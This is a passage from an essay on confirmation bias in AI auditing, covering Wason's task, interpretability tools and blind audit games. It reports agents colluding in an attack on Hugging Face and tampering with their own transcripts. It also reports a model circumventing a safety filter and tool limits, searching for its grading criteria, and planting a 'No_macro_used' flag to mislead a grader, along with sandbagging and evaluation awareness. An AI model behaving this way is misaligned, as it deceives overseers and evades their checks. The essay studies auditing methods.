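The actual number was nine. Adding the probabilities for nine or more gives 0.034, so the published value is one-sided: it counts only results in the direction that Yanai and Lercher predicted. A two-sided test also counts equally improbable results in the other direction, here two or fewer, and gives 0.040. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have predicted the direction, though Yanai and Lercher don't mention using one. The small sample matters more, because if one of the nine had missed the gorilla, even the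 one-sided value would have been 0.076.

Wagenmakers and Gronau find the idea plausible but the evidence modest. In their reanalysis, the data are 5.88 times more probable if having a hypothesis makes people more likely to miss the gorilla than if it has no effect. This number, the Bayes factor, falls to about 3 when the analysis allows an effect in either direction. A reader who started at even odds should end up about 85% confident that there is an effect in the first case and 75% in the second.

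The difference could also have other explanations. The students with hypotheses had more work to do, and three unrelated tasks might have distracted them as much. Another 11 students never started or soon gave up, apparently more of them in the group with hypotheses (odds ratio 2.15, P = 0.21), so the remaining students in the two groups may not have been comparable.

It is also unclear whether the students overlooked anything in front of them. Those with hypotheses could answer their questions without plotting the data, and Yanai and Lercher found that they very often didn't plot it. Students who didn't plot the data never had the gorilla on their screens, so their failure to find it is closer to a biased search than to the inattention of the people who watched the film. A standard plot or a routine scan of every transcript would help an auditor who otherwise skips looking at the data, but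 not one who looks straight at the result and notices only what they were counting.

### Can anyone search without a hypothesis?

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, reject the idea of exploring data without a hypothesis. They argue that someone has to choose what to measure and how to look at it, and that each choice expresses an expectation, or "proto-hypothesis", about what might be interesting. Different choices lead to different findings. This is a strong form of theory-ladenness that covers software and statistical methods as well as observers.

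Felin and colleagues also doubt that the gorilla has much to do with discovery. A gorilla shape in health data is as irrelevant to health as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. Everybody already knows what a gorilla looks like, but a scientist may need a new idea to recognise a discovery. Felin and colleagues mention an experiment in which expert radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, and 83% missed an inserted gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. The radiologists would presumably have found it if asked to look for anything unusual, so what they noticed depended on the question rather than on the gorilla's size.

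The two biologists answered that their critics had stretched the word "hypothesis" to cover every human thought. They used the word to mean an idea that someone sets out to test. Explorers need plenty of background knowledge, as the original article had said, but they can have it without testing a particular idea. The gorilla was just a convenient way to register whether students had plotted the data, and the hypotheses were included to test whether they would distract people.

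In their rejoinder *Data bias* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues discuss a discovery by their co-author Denis Noble, a physiologist. His team found an electric current in heart cells that behaved almost exactly as their model predicted but didn't reverse direction when it should have, so they nicknamed it the "funny" current. Many currents behave this way, and nobody would have found this one funny without the model. Felin and colleagues conclude that the alternative to a hypothesis that blinds researchers is a better hypothesis.

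Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a hypothesis. Felin and colleagues are right that people need expectations to be surprised, which was also Kuhn's point about anomalies. But their remark about the radiologists supports the practical claim they are attacking. "Look for anything unusual" may count as a proto-hypothesis, but it excludes far less than "look for nodules", and by their own account it would have made the gorilla easier to find. Their advice to find a better hypothesis is also hard to follow for someone who has no reason to think the current one is making them miss anything. Auditors cannot get rid of all expectations, but they can spend part of the audit on a vaguer question than the one they started with.

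### Language models on Wason's task

Language-model agents now do much of the searching in audits, so it matters whether they search as Wason's students did. Jhaveri and colleagues turned his task into a game. A model receives three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. It then alternates between guessing the rule and proposing a new triple, and a program reports whether each triple fits. Each game has 45 of these rounds, and the model succeeds if any of its guesses is correct.

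Every starting triple fits four different rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". If the hidden rule is "at least one multiple of 3" and the model guesses "all odd", testing 3, 5, 7 will get a "yes" and seem to confirm the guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would also get a "yes", which would refute the guess because those numbers are even.

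The researchers played 80 such games with each of eleven models. Six write out long reasoning before they answer and five do not, and three Qwen models appear in both groups. All eleven mostly tested triples that fitted their current guess. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and the success rate from 6% to 73%. In Wason's study, the six students who were right at their first announcement averaged a ratio of 1.79, although he calculated it somewhat differently and did not make them guess after every test.

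Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, but this correlation does not show that biased testing causes failure. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The two smaller Qwen models showed the same pattern. Good reasoning about the answers can evidently make up for a one-sided choice of tests.

Changing the instructions for the same model is a more direct test. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two methods that psychologists had developed for people. In "Think-in-Opposites", they told the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a new triple with the opposite property. In "Dual-Goal", they told it to discover two rules, DAX and MED, where MED covers every triple that DAX excludes. A triple that breaks DAX therefore fits MED, so the model can look for it as a positive case.

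The paper reports that such instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six models that reason at length. The other five averaged about 19% without the instructions. Think-in-Opposites raised that to 25%, and Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%.

Even where success improved, reduced bias may not fully explain the gain. With Think-in-Opposites, the success rate of the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 50% to 59%, while its ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37.

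A second game used the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children learn about causes. The player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on and by what rule. With Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 57% to 86% when it reasoned at length. Without lengthy reasoning, its score fell from 64% to 56%, although it ran more tests that contradicted its guesses. The habit could also be trained. After training on its own Think-in-Opposites answers to the number game, Qwen3-8B did better on the Blicket test even without the instruction, though not as well as with it. On a set of competition mathematics problems, where it could retry after each wrong answer, its final score rose from 33% to 60%.

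Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge an important limit on applying these results to auditing. Their hidden rules are mostly broad, as Wason's was, and Klayman and Ha would expect positive tests to fail on such rules. An auditing agent with the same habits might do well when a model misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger that the agent has roughly guessed, but it would do worse if the misbehaviour were much more general than the agent thought. Newer auditing agents may also search differently from the strongest model in the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025.

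### An agent that looked in the wrong place

The hidden-goal audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is closer to real work than a number game. The target model's early training, called pretraining, included text about the supposed biases of reward models, and later training taught it to act on most of them. The auditing agent had to report the root cause and as many of the resulting behaviours as it could find.

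The researchers tried to limit the prior information in the agent and its tools. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that introduced this model organism. They also trained the SAE and the NLA on general text that excluded the documents about the invented Oxford paper. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data but failed when its training data left those documents out, so the first SAE might have been little more than a way to search for the incriminating documents.

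In the hidden-goal audit described earlier, agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the difference to a strong expectation that misalignment comes from later training, because the agents with all the data mainly searched data from later training. The extra data let these agents act on that expectation, which was wrong in this case.

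The explanation is plausible, but a smaller collection of documents is also easier to search, whatever the agent expects. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give agents all the data and tell some of them that the fault might have come from any stage of training. If those agents did as well as the ones with only pretraining data, expectations would explain the difference.

The agents' expectation was also partly correct, which may have made it harder to abandon. Later training had taught the target its odd behaviours, so an agent that searched there could find real evidence of them, such as chocolate in recipes. Nothing it found would contradict the idea that the fault began in later training. Similarly, the student in the 2-4-6 task received accurate "yes" answers but still ended up with the wrong rule.

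Better tools did not fully solve the problem either. The NLA helped agents with all the data or none of it, but not agents with only the pretraining data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction from a simple search for those agents. The NLA mostly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed with the idea of reward-model bias, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. Agents can also have a useful tool and barely use it, as happened in AuditBench.

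The human researchers also had to interpret evidence. They started with a grading rubric from earlier work, but decided that it gave too little credit to reports that established the root cause from the model's internal states rather than its training data, so they added a clause to credit that evidence. The change is reasonable, since an audit without training data could hardly succeed otherwise. But it also favours the kind of evidence that their own new tool produces, so someone with no stake in the tool should check it. The researchers finalised the rubric before applying it to all the runs, which prevented them from adjusting it further to suit the final results.

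### When AI agents read the evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research tried to reconstruct what happened. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

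This investigation examined written actions and reasoning rather than activations, but reading it all posed the same problem. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check.

Some of the analysis agents' errors had nothing to do with expectations. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR was worried about a bias in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.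 When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

This is biased interpretation but not, strictly, confirmation bias, because the analysis agents seem to have adopted the ideas of the agents they were investigating, whereas Wason's students clung to their own. The effect on an audit could be just as bad, because a transcript written by a deceptive model will often contain an innocent explanation. As this case illustrates, a second reader of the same kind is also a weak check.

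The wording of the investigators' question also affected the answers. A search for agents that showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts found that at least 20% did. Earlier searches used looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of tampering, and produced estimates of around 50%. METR thinks the 20% figure is probably an underestimate, and readers need to know the criteria to interpret either estimate.

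Humans made interpretive mistakes too. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a phase of some large project. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. METR also acknowledges that its staff did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions.

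The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR did not notice it lying in its analysis but was not confident it could detect this. METR thinks a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the investigating agents' errors, but that an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible without those agents.

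In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) checked AI readers' judgments of transcripts against labels already assigned by METR's human reviewers. When they allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the strongest readers caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do.

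Those are good results, but they would still leave many false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, such a reader would catch about 80 of them and also flag 495 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. People would then have to decide which flags to believe, and an auditor who expects sandbagging may believe more than one in seven. Both detection rates are also for misbehaviour that someone had named before the reading began. A reader that catches 80% of sandbagging might catch far less of a harmful behaviour that its instructions do not mention.

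## Searching for named concepts and searching without them

An AI reader looking for sandbagging has the whole transcript, so it might also notice some other problem. A probe returns one number about one concept, so it should be the method most likely to be limited to what its users already had in mind.

### The argument against probes

To train a probe, someone must first sort example texts by whether a concept is present. The trained probe measures only how far an activation lies in the direction that separates the two groups. Nobody can sort texts by a concept they have never thought of, so no list of probes, however long, includes one for an unanticipated danger, and probing will not find it.

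Everything up to the last clause is correct. But the probes on the list may still respond to the danger, because a probe's score rises whenever anything moves the activation in its direction. Suppose a probe has direction $w$ and the unnamed concept has direction $u$, both of length 1. If the model adds an amount $a$ of the unnamed concept to its activation, the score changes by

$$a\,(w \cdot u) = a\cos\theta$$

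where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. At 60 degrees, the probe responds half as strongly as it would to the same amount of its own concept. At right angles it does not respond at all.

The argument is almost right for a danger unrelated to anything on the list. If activations contain 4,096 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64. A hundred probes at right angles to one another would capture on average only 100/4,096, or about 2.4%, of the squared length of a random direction. But the directions that represent dangers are presumably not random. An unforeseen way of harming users may well have something in common with secrecy or rule-breaking, which auditors already list.

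Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a named concept appearing in an unexpected context. During training, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug in the exercise had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered this, an SAE feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active, and a monitoring system flagged the transcript. Monitoring a feature because of its label is much like using a probe, and the auditors' list of labels would not have included one for a missing deletion tool.

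The model's solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding. The feature only gave someone a reason to read the transcript, and the reader had to work out what was wrong. An auditor who only wanted to measure guilt might have dismissed the feature's activation as a false alarm, since emptying a file is hardly immoral.

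### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are often a poor choice for detection and steering, where the researcher starts with a concept, such as flattery, and acts on it. They consider SAEs a very good choice for what they call discovery, where the researcher starts with a question and gets concepts back.

Peng and colleagues base the first half of their claim on two large evaluations by other researchers. One used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that a classifier trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did no better than one trained directly on the activations. The other covered 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did, and prompting was also better than the SAE at steering. These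 results led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to make SAE research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues attribute the detection results to the information lost when an SAE rebuilds activations imperfectly.

The evidence for discovery is thinner and comes partly from the same researchers. Movva and others trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, picked the features that best predicted reader engagement, and had a language model label them. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than with rival methods, and human raters found them more helpful. A similar study of the human preference data that developers use to train chatbots found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected those stressing environmental sustainability. A third study, on how a model adds 36 and 59, found one feature for a final digit of 5 and another for sums of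 roughly 40 plus 50, which combined to give 95.

Peng and colleagues explain in a footnote that the researcher may already know an "unknown" concept, but not know that it answers the question. For example, a researcher familiar with the concept of surprise might not know that it predicts clicks. Finding such concepts is still useful to an auditor, because a familiar concept in an unexpected role can be dangerous. However, this does not cover a danger that nobody has the words for, since a person or model has to label the feature.

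The headline study also had a named concept, engagement, among its inputs. Its SAE features could be ranked because someone had recorded how readers responded to each headline. An auditor looking for features that predict harm needs transcripts already marked as harmful, so they would have to anticipate the harm, though not its cause. Peng and colleagues list "What undesirable behaviors do LLMs exhibit?" as a question for future SAE research, but it comes without data labeled in this way.

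One advantage of discovery is that once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the headlines for it directly and test the prediction without the SAE, so an unreliable feature does little harm. This check also protects against the plausible explanations that some methods produce even for random networks. But it catches only bad suggestions, and can't reveal that the SAE has no feature for the concept that matters.

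### Whether learning can do without theory

An SAE isn't told which features to learn, so its features can seem to come from the model alone. Philosophers have debated a similar hope in science, that machine learning could discover patterns without a theory if it had enough data.

Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this hope the "theory-free ideal" and rejects it. Machine learning generalises from a sample to new cases, and philosophers since Hume have recognised that justifying this requires assumptions beyond the sample. Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems show that if every possible environment is equally probable, no learning algorithm generalises better on average than any other. An algorithm that does well in this world must therefore rely on assumptions that suit this world. Researchers also bring in theory when they formulate the problem, collect the data,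 design and train the model, and judge the results.

Andrews thinks the ideal does harm in practice, because researchers who believe they have made no assumptions do not check the ones they have made. Biologists who study gene activity in single cells often compress hundreds of thousands of measurements per cell into a two-dimensional plot and read its clusters as groups of similar cells. Enthusiasts praise the method as free from human bias. The computational biologists Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a simple shape they already knew, and the plot made the shape unrecognisable and added groupings that were not in it. An auditor who plots thousands of SAE features to look for clusters could run the same test first.

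Termine, Ratti and Facchini, in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, take a different view of how scientists build such models. To write a standard model of an epidemic, someone has to know that susceptible people catch the disease from infected people, who later recover or die. But an engineer who has trained a network to spot signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans could retrain it to spot arthritis in similar images of knees without knowing anything about knees. Termine and colleagues call this kind of model-building "theory-indifferent". They accept that scientists need theory to use the finished model, and that theory can enter the model through the data, which they call "theory-infection". A database that biologists organised by their own categories passes those categories on to any model trained on it.

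Much of the disagreement is about the word "theory". Andrews uses it for any prior conception of the subject, including a learner's built-in assumptions. Termine and colleagues reserve it for knowledge of the particular science. A network designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together would be theory-laden for Andrews but not for Termine and colleagues, because that assumption is not knowledge about knees.

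Both papers are about scientific uses of machine learning, but the distinction between building and infection also applies well to audits. The formula for training an SAE has no term for deception or any other concept, and engineers can apply it to different language models. An auditor's expectations enter mainly through the texts they run through the model and the labels they accept. An NLA is harder to classify because its training begins with descriptions that someone else has written.

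### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues choose one layer of the target model, run a large collection of text through the model, and rescale each activation at that layer to length 1. The half of the NLA that writes, called the activation verbalizer (AV), has the same design as the target. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and it writes an explanation $z$. The other half, the activation reconstructor (AR), has only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads $z$ and outputs a guess at the original activation $h$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

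$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right], \quad \text{where } z \text{ is a text that the AV writes for } h$$

Suppose $h$ has two numbers instead of thousands and equals (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) from one explanation, the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If it outputs (1, 0) from another, the error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. Training would make the first explanation more probable.

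Plain copies of the target model are a bad starting point, because the verbalizer has not been trained to read an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Training therefore starts with the Claude Opus 4.5 summaries mentioned earlier. Each summary covers a passage cut off at a random point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

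From then on, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions instead of being given them. Reinforcement learning rewards it for descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct more accurately from them. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable prose.

The researchers measured progress by the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathcal{L}_0$, where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error from always guessing the average activation. This fraction was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the worked examples and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

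The loss does not require explanations to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the worked examples, some explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The two halves could also develop a private code that looks like normal prose. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

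### What the designers put in

Expectations enter most obviously through the worked examples. The instructions to Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers say are deliberately leading, ask for the four or five features that matter most for predicting the next words. They suggest ten types of feature, including unclosed brackets, signs of genre and the momentum of a story, but none concerns a model's own goals or its beliefs about who is watching.

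NLA explanations later mentioned rewards, tests and graders, so further training must have taught the verbalizer to mention things outside the suggested list. However, the explanations kept the layout of Claude's descriptions, with short paragraphs under bold headings, throughout training, so they may also have kept some of Claude's habits in what to mention. Researchers could test this by starting two NLAs from different sets of descriptions and comparing what they write about the same activations.

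The verbalizer's own prompt also gives it the role of a meticulous AI researcher on an important investigation and calls for four or five snippets of text. An activation that contains only one important thing will therefore still get several snippets.

The designers' choice of layer also matters. In the hidden-goal audit, NLAs at a later layer missed the idea of reward-model bias. An NLA may be unable to put some information into words at any layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on a planted behaviour. A model might be unable to describe its trigger even though other tools can detect it.

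### False claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied invented details by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out each checkable claim in the explanations and judge it against the text. One explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text's subject. Claims that recurred across the explanations for a text's last ten tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking single claims. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training.

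The researchers therefore advise people to read explanations for their themes and to trust repeated claims more. This advice fits their data, but it gives the reader's expectations more influence, because it is easier to read an expected theme into an explanation than an expected quotation. Repetition may also be weaker evidence than it seems, since neighbouring activations share much of their information and could cause the verbalizer to repeat a mistake. Most importantly, the figures cover only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about a model's intentions could be higher or lower.

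### Russian answers to English questions

The case of Claude Opus 4.6's Russian replies is persuasive despite all this, because the researchers confirmed the cause in the training data. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but this does not seem to explain the answer. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne".

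They then examined five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. In each case, the explanations persistently mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model used it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the result did not simply reflect a general tendency of the NLA to mention foreign languages.

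The model seemed to focus heavily on the user's "real" native language, with hardly any evidence for it. A model trained on half-translated data would learn to guess the original language from faint traces in the English, so the researchers suspected that the training data contained such text, and they later found it.

It is less clear how much credit the NLA deserves. An engineer who saw the strange replies might have searched the training data for English prompts with foreign answers straight away, and the paper does not compare the two approaches. The NLA contributed the idea that the model was inferring who the user was, which made translated prompts a likely cause.

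The idea of a Russian speaker was also an ordinary concept, like surprise and headlines. The researchers didn't have to invent it, only to learn that it mattered here. They also searched for named concepts as soon as they had some, since counting languages in the five transcripts meant deciding in advance which words to count.

### Leading questions

The researchers could instead have asked an activation oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian. But, as they point out, an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question without using the activation, which is a good reason to trust the unprompted explanations more.

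A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" to the question 90% of the time when the model represents the user as Russian and 30% of the time when it does not, so a "yes" multiplies the odds by 3. Suppose also that an NLA mentions Russian unprompted in 30% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, so a mention multiplies the odds by 30. An auditor who started out 5% confident would be about 14% confident after the oracle's "yes" alone, or 61% confident after the NLA's mention alone.

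When the result is negative, the advantage shifts to the oracle. A "no" from the oracle divides the odds by 7, but NLA output that doesn't mention Russian reduces them by less than a third, because the output usually doesn't mention Russian either way. An auditor with a definite suspicion may therefore do better to ask the oracle about it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the oracles they trained were sensitive to how questions were worded. Simple rewording, such as asking whether an assistant gave an answer out of ethical concern instead of asking why it gave that answer, changed scores by around 10% in either direction. On a request about getting past electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave the irrelevant explanation that users choose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it is easy to remember. The researchers note that their simple training recipe probably made both problems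 worse, so better oracles may be less suggestible.

An NLA's prompt is the same for every activation, so it cannot favour Russian in particular. But a reader who searches 5,000 explanations for signs of deception reintroduces the leading question, and some of those explanations will mention deception even when the model isn't being deceptive.

### Two audits of new Claude models

Anthropic has used both ways of searching on models it was about to release. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an audit that began by searching without named concepts. The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared two snapshots of the model, one from early in the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and one from the end. On each of several sets of prompts, they ranked features by how much their average activation had increased.

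Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and AI safety discussions were among the ten that increased most on tests of misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that the model had come to represent such tests more strongly as artificial. For one set of tempting scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

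They then suppressed these features and other directions connected with artificial situations. In 100 of the tempting scenarios, the unmodified model never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random features of the same size produced none. This is good evidence that recognising a test was part of the reason the model behaved well.

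The discovery was not very surprising, though. The researchers already knew that the model was increasingly saying it was being tested. They also chose the prompts, and four of the eight sets were tests of misbehaviour. A language model wrote most of the labels, but in the published rankings people had rewritten the labels of 13 of the 40 entries for the misbehaviour tests and none of the 20 for a flattery test and ordinary chat questions.

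A feature for sexual roleplay, one of those the researchers relabelled, ranked in the top ten for three of the four misbehaviour tests and first for the one about financial crimes. They did not include it among the four features they singled out for study. They may have had good reasons, but an auditor with a different worry could have started with that feature and given a different account of the same rankings.

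Another method in the same audit turned up something closer to a surprise. The researchers exaggerated the differences between the new model and an older one by adjusting the scores that determine the next token:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the new model, and a larger $\alpha$ moves the result further from the old one. The amplified model talked more about being tested, as expected. It also became blunt, sometimes responding to a factual mistake by offering "a reality check". Anthropic suggests that training against flattery could make a model rude if taken too far.

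For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic started from a list of concepts that included reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. The researchers used contrasting pairs of texts to find matching SAE features, and added others that had caught their attention in individual transcripts. During training, they regularly sampled transcripts and flagged any in which one of these features reached the 99th percentile of a reference set.

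At that threshold, each feature flags about one ordinary transcript in a hundred, so most flags are false alarms. Software based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups with a mundane explanation, such as the model reading a story about deceit. It then picked out concerning behaviour for people to review. Besides the emptied files, reviewers also found a transcript in which the model searched the computer for the criteria for its score. In another, it got around a limit on its tools by opening an application that let it run commands. Both behaviours are close to what the researchers had listed.

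The two designs miss different things. An average hides rare events. If a feature reaches 50 in one transcript out of 1,000 and stays at zero in the rest, the average rises by only 0.05. The Mythos monitoring uses the maximum, so it would catch the spike, but only if the feature is on its list. An auditor could in principle watch the maximum of every feature, but with 100,000 features, each ordinary transcript would set off about 1,000. So naming concepts in advance is partly a way to keep the amount of reading manageable.

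Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a third approach, explicitly aimed at "unknown unknowns". The tool learns features for two models at once and reserves part of its list for features that only one model has. Comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. They found the feature again in all five repeated runs.

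The researchers chose this pair of models because of earlier reports that a DeepSeek model refuses to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, so they already had reason to look for censorship. A feature for "American exceptionalism" in the Llama model is a better candidate for an unexpected finding. It appeared in four of five runs, and amplifying it made the model assert American superiority. Suppressing it had no notable effect, so it is unclear whether the feature influences the model's normal answers. A single comparison can also produce thousands of candidate features, and researchers have to choose which ones to amplify or suppress.

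### Whether activations add anything to the transcript

An auditor who reads activations usually reads the transcript too, and the transcript may already contain the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all the tasks they used to measure their NLAs' progress. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether three activation-reading tools give an investigator any information beyond what is in the transcript.

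The CHIVE system collects unexpected behaviours and runs experiments on them. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI model flags anything odd. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, sampling new responses each time to see whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. In one case, a model made a coding error when writing a random-number function, apparently because the names of the function's inputs misled it. CHIVE can test this explanation by renaming the inputs, which should prevent the error if the explanation is right.

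For the test, another agent saw a transcript, a behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also make five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of them did better than the agents that only read the transcript. The result held across two target models and three families of predicting agents, despite various attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

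The tools did help in some cases, such as the coding example, where the NLA's description of what the model was generating pointed towards the misleading names. In other cases, the output lacked the relevant information or misled the agent. It usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that one led to the other.

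Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story, and that the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones. They add that auditors often want to know what a model believed, which is a different question from what would have changed its behaviour. Auditors also tend to report unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may contain more information than the average output in the test. The researchers still find it discouraging that the tools did not help even with simple behaviours that anyone could check.

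Karvonen and colleagues add that statements about belief often imply a prediction. In the Mythos audit, for example, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model planned to have the user add it later. SAE features for evasion and secrecy became active, but the text descriptions of the model's activations portrayed the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic took this to mean that the model knew it was circumventing a check but did not think this was wrong. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this reading is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the workaround illegitimate. The activations don't show whether it would have, and a clean experiment to test this would be hard to design.

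They also recommend that auditors separate findings that are evident in the transcript from those that require the tools. In another training transcript, Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, used one anyway, and defined a variable "No_macro_used" with the value "True". NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, which many people would have suspected from the variable's name.

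The test also doesn't measure whether an NLA helps find unanticipated dangers, because every agent received a specific claim to judge. In Peng and colleagues' terms, the concept was an input. An NLA could be useless for judging existing claims but still good at suggesting new ones. The hidden-goal audit came closer to testing this, and the NLA did help there, although the agents knew that something was wrong with the model. CHIVE's search for odd behaviour used only the models' responses. Researchers could give two groups of agents the same transcripts with no claim attached, let only one group read activations, and count how many of each group's hypotheses hold up in an experiment.

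## Blind audit games

Researchers can count how many of an auditor's hypotheses are right only if they know which flaws the model has. Nobody knows this for a new model, so in a blind audit game, researchers ask auditors to examine model organisms without telling them which flaws, if any, the models contain. The blinding matters because almost any tool looks informative to a person who already knows what it should reveal. An auditor who knows that a model favors chocolate will notice every activation related to cake, and cannot tell whether they would have noticed these activations otherwise.

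### Who knows what

In a blind audit game, trainers, often called the red team, plant flaws in models. Auditors, or the blue team, examine the models and report what they find. Graders, who know the truth, compare the report with it. Only the auditors are blind. They may not be told whether a given model has a flaw, how many models in a set have one, what kind of flaw it is, or how the trainers planted it. Knowing any of these facts gives auditors an expectation that is certain to be right, which auditors of a new model don't have.

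Interpretability researchers at OpenAI used auditing games to measure their progress several years before anyone played them with today's chatbots. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked human teams to audit a language model with a hidden goal. The goal concerned the kind of reward-model biases that the NLA researchers later used. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams detected it. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

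Every team in that game had a flawed model, so any team that suspected a flaw was right. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added harmless models to penalise unfounded suspicion. Their auditors also had a different kind of task. Taylor and Bloom, in *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a commentary on the same work, point out that finding a hidden goal means choosing from many hypotheses, while catching a sandbagger means weighing the evidence for a single hypothesis given in advance.

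### Two sandbaggers and three decoys

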